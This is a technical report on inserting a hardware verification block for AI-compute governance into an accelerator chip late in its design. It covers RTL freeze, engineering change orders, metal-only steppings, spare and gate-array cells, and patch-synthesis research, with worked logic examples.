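# Adding a verification block to an AI chip late in its design: change orders, metal-layer respins and reuse of existing security circuits

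## How an AI chip is designed and made, and when its design closes

An AI accelerator is a processor for the large matrix calculations that train and run AI models. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD spend years designing each one and then pay a foundry, most often TSMC of Taiwan, to manufacture it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors.

Few companies can design or make such chips, and governments have begun to use them to control AI. US export rules restrict who may buy the most powerful ones. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Rules like these depend on facts that outsiders find hard to check, such as where a chip went after its sale or how much computation it has done. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on companies'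 self-reported compute figures.

One proposed remedy is a verification block, a circuit with firmware (the low-level software that runs on it) that lets an outside party check facts about a chip's identity, location or use, or that enforces a limit on use. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that factories keep making chips without such circuits, which adds to a stock that is harder to govern. They therefore regard large changes to an accelerator's design as less promising, because those could take several years to reach production. A block that could be added to a design already under way would arrive sooner.

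### What a verification block has to do

A verification block has to hold a cryptographic key, observe or limit the chip's work, and communicate with an outside party. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes a small circuit that generates a random number, sends it to an authorising body, and adds to a usage allowance when it receives a licence signed for that number. Each operation uses part of the allowance, and when none is left, the circuit halts a piece of logic that the chip cannot work without.

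Petrie's block holds only a public key, which can be used to verify a licence but not to create one, so an attacker who reads the key out of the silicon still cannot forge licences. A block that reports on its own chip also needs a private key. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues describe, the chip would generate a key pair, a registry would keep the public key, and the chip would sign its meter readings with the private key so that a verifier could tell which device they came from. The same private key can support a location check, in which servers at known places send the chip a challenge and time its signed reply.

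*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes a whole "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything the chip exchanges data with. The processor would sit inside an enclosure that erases the private key if anyone tampers with the enclosure.

The kind of key matters for a late addition because a public key can be a fixed pattern in the circuit, identical on every chip, while a private key needs protected storage and must be different on each chip.

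The circuit can be small. Petrie estimates that the signature-checking logic needs roughly 9,000 gates and the whole block under 40,000 transistors, counting four transistors to a gate. Ten thousand copies would take up about 0.5% of an H100. This small size matters less when changing an existing design than when starting a new one, because late in a design engineers need 9,000 gates that are free, close to the right signals and within reach of new wiring.

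The H100 already has some of the observing circuits, in the form of counters for floating-point operations, memory accesses and traffic between chips. Ansari considers them the cheapest starting point for metering but the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware can access them and their designers meant them for debugging.

### From specification to RTL freeze

Wong, Patel and Kundojjala (2026), in *The EDA Primer*, divide the making of a chip into thirteen stages, from planning to volume production. In practice the stages overlap, and engineers return to earlier ones when they find faults late. The work still follows this order closely enough that we can ask what can change at each stage and how much work engineers would have to repeat.

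During planning and architecture, the company sets targets for performance, power, area and cost, and gives each functional part of the chip a region of the die (the piece of silicon). At this point, the company can add a verification block by adding a requirement to the specification. Area budgets can still grow, and nobody has to redo finished work.

Engineers then write the register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes how data moves between the chip's registers on each clock tick. They usually write it in the language SystemVerilog, and software later generates the gates from it. Wong and colleagues estimate that only 20–30% of the RTL in most modern systems-on-chip is custom in-house work. The rest is blocks that the company licenses or reuses. This supports Petrie's view that inserting a security block would be standard procedure, though that holds only while the RTL is still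 open to changes.

While engineers write the design, they also carry out design verification, which here means testing that the design does what its specification requires, not checking compliance with a law or treaty. They simulate the chip on millions of random but valid inputs and prove selected properties mathematically. Depending on the design, this takes up to 70% of total project effort. A block added during this stage needs its own tests, and engineers must repeat the tests of every part it touches.

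Security circuits are particularly disruptive to add late in a design. OpenTitan is an open-source project, backed by Google and others, to build a root of trust, the small circuit that holds a device's key and checks the first code to run. OpenTitan's *Generalized Project Milestone Definitions* warns from experience that adding protections against attack can greatly disrupt design verification that is nearly complete. The project therefore schedules this hardening as a separate milestone before the freeze.

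RTL freeze comes when the tests have exercised everything on the team's coverage lists and no serious bugs remain open. After the freeze, the chip's function may change only through an engineering change order (ECO), a controlled, local edit. After each ECO, the team repeats testing and runs equivalence checking, a mathematical proof that two descriptions of a circuit compute the same function. For an added block, the proof can show that the edited gates match the edited RTL, but only further design verification can show that the new RTL is correct.

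Sources differ on how firm the freeze is. Wong and colleagues describe a locked design that admits only bug fixes under strict review. OpenTitan also limits changes to bug fixes, but lets each project decide whether those need a formal ECO immediately or only after a later "final release" milestone. Synopsys (2022), one of the three large makers of chip-design software, lists critical new features among the ordinary reasons for an ECO after the freeze. The ban on new functions therefore looks like a management rule that a company can waive if it wants a function badly enough, though any change after the freeze still requires repeat work.

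Firmware has a looser schedule than the circuit. Programmers start writing it months before the first real chip exists, by loading the RTL onto large arrays of reconfigurable chips that imitate the finished product at about 50 MHz. A company could test a verification block's firmware on the same equipment. Code in read-only memory is an exception because it is part of the circuit, so it must be final when the circuit's design closes. The same applies to Petrie's public key, which would be stored in the same kind of memory.

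### From netlist to masks

After the freeze, synthesis software turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. It picks the gates from a library of ready-made standard cells. Placement software then places each cell on the die, other tools build the network that distributes the clock signal, and routing software draws the wires.

Each later design step adds to the work engineers must redo after a change. If the change comes before placement, they must resynthesize part of the chip and repeat the equivalence check. After placement, they must also find free space for the new gates near the signals they will monitor, and route the wires through a crowded layout. A large block may displace other cells, which changes wire lengths and therefore the timing of unrelated circuits.

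Timing is the less obvious obstacle. A signal has to get through its gates and wires before the next tick of the clock, so the slowest path limits the speed of the whole design. A block that only counts clock cycles can sit away from the busy paths, but one that switches essential logic on and off lies on a path and adds delay to it. Petrie suggests placing such blocks where the chip's pipelines have time to spare, and designers have far more freedom to do this before the layout exists.

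Signoff is the final round of checks. Engineers confirm that the layout obeys the foundry's geometric rules and matches the netlist. They also confirm that signals arrive on time across the expected range of voltages, temperatures and manufacturing variation, and that every transistor receives enough power. If they edit the design at this stage, they repeat the checks on the affected parts of the layout.

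OpenTitan sets a "final ECO" milestone shortly before signoff. By then, engineers must have put in all the changes that the project's managers approved. A later ECO is still possible, but OpenTitan states that it will delay tapeout.

Tapeout is the handover of the finished layout to the foundry. The foundry's software adjusts the shapes to compensate for optical distortion, and mask-making begins. A mask is the patterned plate that prints one layer of the chip, and a full set for an advanced process costs tens of millions of dollars. A change made before tapeout takes engineering time and causes delay. After tapeout, it also means discarding the masks for every layer it affects.

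### Transistors first, wiring afterwards

A foundry builds a chip upwards from the surface of a silicon wafer, starting with the base layers, which form the transistors. The metal layers, which are the wiring, go on top. Imec, a Belgian research centre, describes them as the final stage of processing. The lowest metal layer connects transistors inside a single cell, the layers above it join cells together, and the thick layers at the top carry power and the clock across the die. Wong and colleagues give a range from 10 metal layers in a low-cost mobile chip to 19 in a high-performance AI processor.

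This order makes late wiring changes possible, because a transistor plays no part in the circuit until metal connects it. If the designers scattered unused gates, or spare cells, across the layout before tapeout, a new set of metal masks can connect those gates to add a function to the chip, while every base-layer mask stays valid. The foundry can also hold back wafers that have transistors but no wiring yet, and finish them with the new masks.

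However, a metal-only change cannot add transistors. The layout at tapeout fixes the number, types and locations of the spare cells, and a metal-only change is limited to those.

*Answers to Top 10 Questions on Performing ECOs in EDI System* (wally1, 2013), a post on the blog of Cadence, another large maker of design software, also separates pre-mask from post-mask changes. Before the masks exist, an ECO may alter any layer. Afterwards, engineers tell the routing software which metal layers it may use, for instance only the lowest three, and build the new logic from spare cells or from gate-array cells, which are blocks of unconnected transistors that wiring can turn into various gates. Siemens, the third large toolmaker, presents metal-only ECOs as a way to make small design changes. Whether 9,000 gates counts as small depends on how many spare and gate-array cells the chip has.

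### First silicon and steppings

The first chips back from the foundry are labelled A0. Engineers mount them on test boards, look for behaviour that departs from the specification, and work around some faults in firmware. For others, they can test a repair on a single chip with a focused ion beam, which cuts and adds microscopic wires, before committing the repair to new masks.

Each revision of the silicon is called a stepping and is labeled with a letter and a number, such as A0. By convention, the number changes when only the metal masks change, and the letter changes when the base layers do. Going from A0 to A1 usually means making a few new metal masks and repeating a limited set of checks. Going from A0 to B0 takes the design back through design verification, layout and signoff, usually with a full new mask set. Some products need many rounds. Intel's long-delayed Sapphire Rapids processor,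 for example, reached E5.

Wong and colleagues report that A0 rarely goes into production and that most teams allow time for several steppings. A late verification block could be added in one of these steppings, since the company will probably be buying new masks anyway. In A1, it would be added through metal-layer changes alone. B0 reopens the RTL, so a block that missed the original freeze could be added as ordinary new logic. In either case, the block would compete with bug fixes for engineers' time, and in A1 for spare cells too. A fault in the block could also force another stepping on a product that was otherwise ready, so schedule managers would have good reason to refuse it.

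OpenTitan's first chip went through the whole sequence in public. Google's *OpenTitan RTL freeze* (2023) announced the freeze in June 2023, for a version that the partners would first make as a small batch of engineering samples. Production fabrication began in early 2025, according to Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025), and the chip was on sale inside Chromebooks by March 2026, when Google published *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026). Because this is a small security chip from a new open-source project, its schedule is a poor guide to Nvidia's or AMD's. It does illustrate how long it can take to get from a freeze to a product, even when the design is simple compared with an accelerator.

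After the last stepping passes its tests, the company mounts the chips on boards, qualifies the drivers and operating systems, and raises production to full volume. New masks at this stage affect only chips that have not yet been made.

### The last date for each kind of change

The question about late insertion is the last date on which a company can accept a given kind of change to a given product and still ship it on schedule. With enough delay almost any change is possible, because the company can return to the RTL and start the sequence again. But Wong and colleagues put the cost of even a three-month delay in billions of dollars, so a change that would delay the launch is, for most purposes, too late.

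An accelerator may also have several closing dates. AMD's MI455X spreads 320 billion transistors over 12 logic dies, made on two generations of manufacturing process. Each die design has its own masks, so it has its own freeze and tapeout. After the main computing dies have closed, designers could still add a verification block to a die that closes later, but the block could observe only the signals that reach that die.

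A change to the masks affects only the chips that the foundry makes afterwards, while new firmware can reach chips already running in data centres if their owners install it. The table shows the stage at which each route closes for a product that keeps to its schedule.

| Route | What changes | Stage at which the route closes |
|---|---|---|
| New block in the RTL | The hardware description, and with it any layer of the chip | RTL freeze; it reopens only if the company makes a full-mask stepping such as B0 |
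| Change order before tapeout | The netlist and layout, in any layer | The final ECO milestone, shortly before tapeout signoff |
| Metal-only change | Metal masks only, using spare cells already in the layout | Tapeout of the last stepping before volume production; after that, only later units can have the block |
| Firmware | Code on processors already in the chip | No manufacturing stage; it stays open while the maker issues updates that the chip can accept |

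## Changing the design after the freeze but before the masks are made

Once the RTL has frozen, a company that wants a verification block on its current chip must add it through a functional change order, which alters what the circuit computes and not only how fast it runs. These orders have become routine. Li and Stratman (2025), in *The Future of Functional ECO Automation and Logical Equivalence Checking*, estimate that a chip project around 2010 had one or two of them, each of 1 to 20 gates. They estimate that by 2023 a project on a 3-nanometre process had between 10 and more than 100, some larger than 1,000 gates, and that the work took up the last 5–20% or more of the project. Li and Stratman work for Cadence, which sells software for this job and so has an interest in its growth.

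Petrie estimates that signature checking would take 9,000 gates, which is well above that range. However, most of them would form a separate new circuit, and its connection to the existing chip can be as small as one gate.

### A one-gate change, step by step

Suppose a matrix unit on the chip starts when a request has arrived and its data is ready. The company now wants the unit to start only if an authorisation bit, "auth", is also 1.

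| | Logic |
|---|---|
| Old RTL | enable = request AND ready |
| Old netlist | Gate G1 computes n1 = request AND ready; n1 drives the matrix unit's enable pin |
| New RTL | enable = request AND ready AND auth |
| Patch | Add gate G2, which computes n2 = n1 AND auth; move the enable pin from n1 to n2 |

The old and new circuits give different outputs for only one of the eight combinations of the three inputs. When request and ready are 1 and auth is 0, the old circuit starts the unit and the new one does not.

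Engineers first edit the RTL and rerun the simulations for the affected parts. They also need new test cases, such as one in which auth drops to 0 halfway through a calculation. The equivalence checks that follow cannot catch a mistake in the edited RTL.

The engineers then have to make the same change in the netlist. This is hard because synthesis has merged and renamed signals, and the layout tools have added buffers, clock wiring and test circuits. There may be no gate that corresponds to the edited line. *Engineering Change Order for Combinational and Sequential Design Rectification* (Jiang, Kravets and Lee, 2020) describes the usual solution. Engineers put the new RTL through a quick synthesis with little optimisation, which produces a rough netlist with the right function. Software then compares this netlist with the real one and marks where the two differ.

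Petit and Challier (2012), in *ECO Flow Integration Based on Mask-configurable Logic and Conformal ECO*, recommend running this synthesis with the same tool and version as the original, so that the two netlists are structured similarly. They also check beforehand that the old RTL still matches the netlist from the layout, because any older discrepancies would appear in the comparison alongside the new change.

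Next, the software looks for a small patch. In an example from Li and Stratman, the function of a circuit containing a subtractor has changed. The obvious patch adds a second subtractor and changes hundreds of wires, while the best one changes two.

Even our one-gate patch can go wrong. Suppose a counter of incoming jobs also uses the condition "request AND ready". Synthesis would probably have built one gate, G1, for both the counter and the matrix unit. If the counter should still count unauthorised requests, the patch must move only the matrix unit's pin and leave the counter connected to n1. In *Learning to Automate the Design Updates From Observed Engineering Changes*, Kravets, Jiang and Riener (2020) found this problem in a real industrial change, where only some of the pins on a wire needed the new logic. They concluded that patch software should pick individual pins to edit rather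 than whole wires.

Engineers then prove that the patched netlist matches the new RTL. The checking software feeds the same inputs to both circuits and joins each pair of corresponding outputs with an XOR gate, which outputs 1 if they differ. A satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, then looks for any input that produces a 1. If the solver proves that no such input exists, the circuits are equivalent. Checking this by simulation is impractical for large circuits, because a circuit with n inputs has 2ⁿ input combinations.

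The new gates now need a place on the die. *Intuitive ECO Synthesis for High Performance Circuits* (Ren, Puri and colleagues, 2013) describes the procedure at IBM. The software holds every existing gate in place, puts the new ones into the empty space, and shortens the wires connecting them to other gates. It then resizes the new gates and adds buffers where a signal is too weak. If some paths are still too slow, it can also alter nearby gates.

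This last step can make the physical change much larger than the patch. Ren and colleagues tried the procedure on 12 macros, which are separately designed sections of a processor. The patches totaled 223 gates, but during placement and timing repair the software added 1,256 gates, deleted 556, and moved or resized 775. Some of this work fixed timing faults that predated the patches, and overall timing improved. However, one macro's slowest path met the clock with 2.6 picoseconds to spare before a 27-gate patch and missed it by 12.8 picoseconds afterwards.

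After routing the wires, engineers repeat the signoff checks on timing, power and layout, and update the factory tests. A chip's registers are linked into scan chains, long shift registers through which a test machine loads patterns and reads back results. If the patch adds a register to hold auth, engineers have to connect that register to a chain and use software to generate new test patterns to detect defects in the added logic.

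### How software finds a small patch

Patch software must choose which existing signals to replace, then build the logic that replaces them. In 2017 the ICCAD Contest, an annual competition in chip-design software, included a problem of this kind, with an example circuit small enough to work through by hand.

The circuit has three inputs, a, b and c. Its old netlist computes the output as t OR NOR(b, c), where NOR gives 1 only if both its inputs are 0. The signal t is disconnected, and contestants have to supply logic for it that makes the output match a new specification. The patch may use two other signals from the old netlist, g1 = a AND b and g2 = a XOR c.

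| a b c | Required output | NOR(b, c) | t must be | g1 | g2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | either | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 | either | 0 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the two rows where t must be 0, g1 and g2 are both 0. In the four rows where t must be 1, at least one of them is 1. So t = g1 OR g2 is a correct patch that needs only one gate. Patches built directly from a, b and c take three or four gates. The contest also gave each signal a difficulty score for how hard it would be to use in the layout. By this measure, the one-gate patch scored 4 and the others 15. A patch that used AND instead of OR would also have a difficulty score of 4, but it would fail the equivalence check and get no credit.

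A table like this is impossible for a circuit with hundreds of inputs. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *A Robust Functional ECO Engine by SAT Proof Minimization and Interpolation Techniques*, put the same question to a SAT solver. Let s be the signal to replace and V the existing signals that will feed the patch. The solver looks for two input patterns, x₁ and x₂, that satisfy

[Old(s=0, x₁) ≠ New(x₁)] ∧ [Old(s=1, x₂) ≠ New(x₂)] ∧ [V(x₁) = V(x₂)].

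The first bracket means that s = 0 gives a wrong output for x₁, and the second that s = 1 gives a wrong output for x₂. The third means that the signals in V have the same values in both cases. If the solver finds such a pair, V is unsuitable, because the patch would have to give different outputs for identical inputs. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, there is a patch. A technique called Craig interpolation can then convert the proof into the patch, a formula that uses only the signals in V.

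Searching for good values of s and V is the slowest step. Jiang and colleagues show that when several signals need replacing and each has its own permitted inputs, even deciding whether a patch exists is NEXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Practical tools therefore rely on shortcuts. Ren and colleagues matched signals using names that appear in both versions of the code and designers' guesses, then had software check each match. This cut the total size of their patches from 3,746 gates to 223, about what IBM's engineers achieved by hand.

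| Source | Circuits | Changes | Patch sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 10 circuits of 794 to 30,938 nodes | Edited RTL, or random changes to gates and wires | 1 to 122, counting most gates as 1 and an XOR as 3 |
| Ren and colleagues | 12 IBM processor macros of 3,427 to 105,620 gates | 1 to 6 lines of code each | 1 to 58 gates |
| Li and Stratman | Whole-chip projects in 2023 | Functional change orders of all kinds | 1 to more than 1,000 gates |

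The academic benchmarks are much smaller than an accelerator, and their changes are edits to existing functions. They are a fair guide to what it takes to connect a verification block to one signal, but little help in estimating what it takes to add the block itself.

Even the connection can be hard to add if it changes a module that the chip repeats many times. Kravets and colleagues describe a change that added one term to one line of code, almost exactly like our auth bit. The chip contained 48 copies of the module with that line, and each copy affected 40 outputs. Because the synthesis software had optimised the whole design as one piece, the copies no longer had the same gates, and the patch could need more than a hundred inputs and outputs. An accelerator also repeats its computing units many times. If the company lays out one unit and copies it whole, engineers can patch it once, but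 if the tools have optimised each copy separately, engineers face the same problem.

Equivalence checking has limits too. The simple form of the check assumes that each register in one version of the circuit has a counterpart in the other. Retiming can break this assumption because it moves registers to different points in the logic. The software then has to compare the circuits' behaviour over many clock ticks, which is much harder. Synopsys' *Accelerate SoC Design Flow with Functional ECO* reports that customers want to use every available optimisation, including retiming.

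Arithmetic is also hard to check. A 32-bit multiplication adds up 32 numbers, and synthesis software can do this in an enormous number of ways. According to Li and Stratman, some designers now accept worse speed, power or area so that the check will finish. Another option is to divide the problem, as Hsu, Wu and colleagues (2015) asked competitors to do in *ICCAD-2015 CAD contest in large-scale equivalence checking and function correction*. For a verification block, it is probably better to avoid the arithmetic and connect to a control signal such as enable.

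### Why a whole block is a different job

Petrie's 9,000-gate block is large compared with the circuits that engineers usually patch. Half of the 12 IBM macros had fewer than 9,000 gates, so adding the block would more than double the size of any of those. Petit and Challier put ordinary change orders at 3–4% of a design. They applied the method to a 10% change in the function of a 50,000-gate encryption circuit and thought it could reach a few tens of percent, beyond which the work could no longer count as a change order. Patch software would also save little effort, because it reuses old logic and a new block has no old version.

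The block first needs space on the chip. Designers place large objects such as memories early and fit the ordinary gates around them. A few thousand gates can be spread through the gaps in a finished layout, though this makes the wires longer. A memory takes up a solid rectangle, so adding one may require moving other circuits. A block added late should therefore store only what fits in ordinary registers.

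Those registers need a clock signal, and adding hundreds of them changes the load on a clock network that engineers have already balanced. If the block and the matrix unit run on different clocks, auth has to pass through extra synchronising circuits. Chips also cut power to idle regions, so a block in one of those regions could lose its count of the remaining allowance whenever the power is cut. Matrix units draw a lot of current, and the supply voltage near them may already be close to its lower limit.

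To let the block exchange messages with systems outside the chip, designers also have to connect it to the chip's internal network, give it addresses that firmware can use, and change the firmware and driver to carry licences or signed reports. For factory testing, they have to add its registers to the scan chains, which could also let an attacker read or change those registers.

The test plan may well be the largest item. The team has to check the block alone and then with resets, power-saving modes, errors and debugging tools. Wong and colleagues report that teams get through about 90% of test cases quickly, but that a single test for the rest can take weeks to write. An enforcement block needs especially thorough tests because a bug could make it stop the chip during an authorised customer's training run.

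How much of this work remains depends on whether the block already exists. A supplier can deliver finished RTL that has passed its own tests, and companies already buy cryptographic circuits this way. This removes the work of writing the block and most of the block-level testing, but not the work of fitting it into the chip. Suppliers also need several months to prepare some kinds of circuit for a new manufacturing process. This could affect the block's random-number generator, which relies on the physical behaviour of the transistors. The part that counts or gates operations depends on the accelerator's signals, so the accelerator's designers would still have to write it.

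If the block does not exist yet, a team has to specify, write and test it before the change order can begin, while colleagues are finishing the layout. A finished block that connects to a few control signals has a reasonable chance of meeting the final ECO milestone if the layout has room. A block that is still a proposal will more likely have to wait for a full-mask stepping or the next product.

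### Microsoft's Braga chip

Braga, a chip in Microsoft's Maia series, is the best-known recent case of features added late to an AI accelerator. The technology news site The Information reported in 2025, citing three people involved, that mass production had slipped by at least six months, from 2025 to 2026. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia's Blackwell*, Microsoft added features during development at OpenAI's request, which made the chip unstable in simulation. Managers still kept the original design-freeze date. Pressure on staff grew, and a wave of resignations followed.

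The new features don't account for the whole delay. Reuters lists staffing constraints and high turnover alongside the unexpected design changes, and TechSpot reports that some teams lost up to 20% of their members. These causes are hard to separate because people apparently left partly over the deadline, which the new features had made harder to meet. The six-month figure was a forecast, and Microsoft did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

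Braga's managers were still defending the freeze date when the trouble began, so the features seem to have arrived before the RTL was frozen, when adding them should be easier. But nobody has said publicly what OpenAI asked for, and features that alter how the chip computes would disturb far more of the design than a separate block with a few connections. The case is evidence that late requests can delay a chip by months, but the six-month delay shouldn't be used as an estimate for adding a verification block.

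### What AI tools speed up

AI has shortened several of these steps, most clearly writing RTL. *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that took 80 hours to build an accelerator for running AI models. Its developers had reported that an earlier version, from about December 2025, had weaknesses that included trouble with timing and a need for very precise specifications. Such agents could probably draft a 9,000-gate block in less than 80 hours. This would remove much of the disadvantage of a block that exists only as a proposal, although the team would still have to test it and fit it into the chip.

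AI models can also help with the change order. They make mistakes, so the better systems combine them with software that checks their answers. *R3A* (2025) assumes that no model can guarantee a correct repair to RTL, so its agents locate likely faults and search through many candidate fixes. In *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (2026), agents translate a netlist back into RTL one logic cone at a time, and a formal checker must prove each translation before the system accepts it. This could help engineers patch a netlist that no longer resembles their code.

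Some newer tools make late changes smaller without using language models. In high-level synthesis, engineers describe a circuit in code much like an ordinary program, and software generates the RTL. A small edit to that code can alter the RTL in many unrelated places, which makes a change order very hard to keep small. Azadi, Rigge and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Based ECO and Patch Generation for High-Level Synthesis*, treat the old and new designs as graphs and compute the smallest set of additions and deletions that turns the old one into the new. Their tool reused up to 95% of the original structure and kept up to 92% of the original timing schedule.

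Layout repair takes many rounds because each fix can create a new fault. In *WaveletECO*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) let language models choose a timing or electrical repair, run it in the design software, and use the result to choose the next one. They also trained a small model for the task that costs an estimated 1/147 as much to run as GPT-6 Astra. A company can run such a model on its own machines, which is useful because foundries require customers to keep process data secret. These systems fill a gap that *PACT* (2026) describes for FPGAs, which are reconfigurable chips: existing software can insert logic into a finished design but cannot automatically decide which change to make. Li and Stratman expect a similar benefit for functional patches, where more than 20 tool options give over a million combinations.

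It is less certain how much of this applies to a leading accelerator. *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025), a survey of AI agents in chip design, found that most academic systems optimise simplified measures such as wire length, or use public manufacturing data that does not reflect the physics of an advanced process. The survey predicted that agents would need more than five years to explore the architecture of a full chip, but that estimate may prove too long, since Design Conductor 2.0 appeared five months after the survey. Commercial tools are moving in the same direction. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites Cadence's June 2026 announcement of a "fully autonomous virtual engineer" for chip design, but classes it as a vendor's claim supported by a specific example of RTL validation.

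Other steps change little. The company still has to decide what the block must do and agree on it with whoever will rely on the block. AI agents can prepare the equivalence and signoff checks and interpret the results, but the checks still have to be run, and rerun after each repair. Better software cannot create space in a full layout, and the foundry still needs months to make the masks and wafers.

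Managers may also use the time saved to launch the chip earlier. Wong and colleagues describe strong pressure to shorten design cycles. If the final ECO milestone moves earlier as quickly as the tools improve, there will be no more time to add a late verification block than there is now.

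## Spare cells and other circuits reserved for later changes

A metal-only change depends on the spare cells that designers left in the original layout, mostly for repairing bugs. A company could build a verification block from these cells if the chip has enough of the right types close enough together.

### How designers place spare cells and connect them later

Designers usually insert spare cells in groups. Wadhwa and Gupta (2015), in *Metal ECO implementation using Mask Programmable cells*, describe a typical group as a mix of buffers, inverters, NAND and NOR gates, multiplexers, latches and flip-flops. A multiplexer passes on one of its inputs, and a flip-flop stores one bit. Layout software then spreads copies of the group across the chip.

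Designers tie each input of a spare cell to a constant 0 or 1 and leave the output unconnected (Kumar, Saxena and colleagues, 2013, *Novel Spare Cell Architecture*). An input left floating could drift to a voltage between the two. The idle gates still leak a little current. Wadhwa and Gupta put the wasted power at about 110 milliwatts on an NXP chip with 44,500 spare cells.

*Advanced Synthesis ECOs with Gate Array Fillers* (Shah, 2014), a thesis written with the chipmaker Nordic Semiconductor, describes how engineers use the cells. The patch from the previous section, for example, needs an AND gate and a flip-flop to hold the auth bit. Software first checks that the layout has a free cell of each type. It then assigns the new gates to particular cells, disconnects the cells' inputs from the constants and routes new wires to them. If there is no free AND gate nearby, a NAND gate followed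 by an inverter does the same job but uses two cells and more wire. Any old gate that the change makes redundant stays on the chip as a spare. Engineers then run the equivalence check, and they compare the old and new layouts layer by layer to confirm that every transistor is in the same place.

### Which cells are useful, and where

Until 2008, methods for choosing and placing spare cells appeared only in patents, which gave no measurements. *Reap What You Sow* (Chang, Markov and Bertacco, 2008) reported the first empirical comparison of these methods. It used ten designs of 67 to 100,776 cells, laid out with a 0.18-micron cell library. The designs included an Alpha processor and four of its modules, parts of two other processors, and two cryptographic circuits.

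To measure how useful each gate type was, they picked a wire at random and collected the signals from all gates within 40 microns. They chose that radius because a more distant cell would need a wire long enough to cause significant delay. Then they simulated the circuit and counted how often one extra gate, fed with signals from this pool, could reproduce another signal in the pool. A high count suggests that a small repair in that area would need few spare cells.

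Control logic scored well. Most of its signals combine the same few conditions, so one gate was often enough, and multiplexers were useful because they can implement an if-then choice. Arithmetic logic scored worse because its signals have less in common. For example, the first and last bits of an adder's output are very different functions. Inverters, NAND gates and NOR gates were generally useful, and XOR gates were the least useful.

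This is another reason to connect a verification block to a control signal. It's less informative about the block itself, which would share few signals with the circuits around it.

Chang, Markov and Bertacco also compared ways of placing the cells. They gave each design about 4% spare cells and simulated repairs to groups of one to six gates. Putting spare cells in the gaps of a finished layout did not slow the original chip, but those cells were often far from the repair. Single cells on a regular grid worked best. Repairs using them added 37% less delay than repairs using cells in the gaps, and 17% less than repairs using islands of nine cells.

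They noted that CPUs of the time had as many as 1% spare cells. They did not measure how useful flip-flops were, and they excluded extensive changes from the study, warning that a change needing many spare cells may be difficult or even impossible to make in metal. A block of 10,000 gates is more than a thousand times the size of the largest repair they tried.

### Assigning gates to scattered cells

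If each new gate in turn is given the nearest suitable spare cell, the last gates may be left with only distant ones. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2009), in *Matching-Based Minimum-Cost Spare Cell Selection for Design Changes*, treated the choice as a matching problem. The software ranks the cells for each gate and the gates for each cell, then looks for a stable matching, which is an assignment in which no gate and cell would both get a higher-ranked match if they were paired with each other instead. On five industrial designs, the method led to lower mask costs than an automated version of the usual hand-editing procedure.

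Jiang and Chang's *ECOS* (2012) extended the method to protect timing and leave room for wires, with promising results on nine industrial designs. In a 2011 conference talk, Huang, Wu and colleagues questioned whether matching was the best choice. They combined the selection of gate types with step-by-step rerouting.

These methods make better use of the spare cells, but they can't change a cell's type. If a change needs 50 flip-flops and the area has only 20 spare ones, engineers have to use others from farther away or build the rest from several NAND gates each.

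### Gate-array cells

Gate-array cells avoid this limit because the new wiring determines which gate they become. Each gate occupies one or more neighbouring tiles of transistors. *ECO Optimization Using Metal-Configurable Gate-Array Spare Cells* (Chang, Jiang and Chang, 2013) uses a cell library in which an inverter takes one tile and a flip-flop takes six. In Shah's library, simple logic takes two tiles and a flip-flop takes nine. Unwired tiles consume no power, so designers can leave many of them on the chip.

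Chang, Jiang and Chang found that gate-array cells, though more flexible, were on average 20% slower than ordinary cells of the same strength. A gate-array cell close to the repair can still be faster overall than a distant ordinary spare cell, because the longer wire adds more delay than the slower gate.

Free tiles also lose value when they are split up, since a flip-flop needs six in a row. The paper measures this with a quantity it calls aliveness. Suppose a library has cells of one tile and six tiles, and a row has k free tiles. If z₁ and z₆ are the numbers of each cell placed there, then

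z₁ + 6z₆ ≤ k.

Aliveness is k²/12, the area of the triangle that this inequality and the two axes enclose. One run of ten free tiles has an aliveness of 8.3. Two separate runs of five have a combined aliveness of only 4.2, and neither can hold a flip-flop.

Chang, Jiang and Chang wrote software that keeps aliveness high and avoids crowding the wires. They tested it on five industrial designs in which gate-array cells took up 0.5–1% of the chip, compared with the 2–5% they report for ordinary spare cells. The software repaired every timing fault in all five designs, while an older method that handled one gate at a time failed on three. They also tested functional changes with three sets of patches on one design, where the software scored 23% better than Huang's method on a combined measure of aliveness and routability.

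Adding a whole block is harder than repairing scattered faults, and Shah is the only one of these researchers to try it. The new function was a 12,000-gate signal-processing circuit, slightly larger than Petrie's block. Commercial change-order software crashed above a certain number of edits, and this circuit needed more. Shah instead designed it as a separate block entirely of gate-array cells, with its own placement and clock network, and placed it on a reserved area of the finished chip. Every transistor in the block had to line up with one already on the chip.

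The layout comparison showed no differences in the polysilicon layer, which forms the transistors' gates, and 536,685 differences in the first metal layer. So in theory the method works for a block of the right size if the chip has a reserved area. In simulation, the block took up 75% more area and used 60% more dynamic power than the same circuit in ordinary cells. Shah estimated that a complete library of gate-array cells would reduce the area penalty to 35% and the power penalty to 30%.

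### Practice on newer processes

Gate-array cells are now a standard product. Synopsys sells a kit that includes flip-flops (some designed for scan testing), latches and multiplexers. Designers can scatter the cells or group them in reserved rows and columns.

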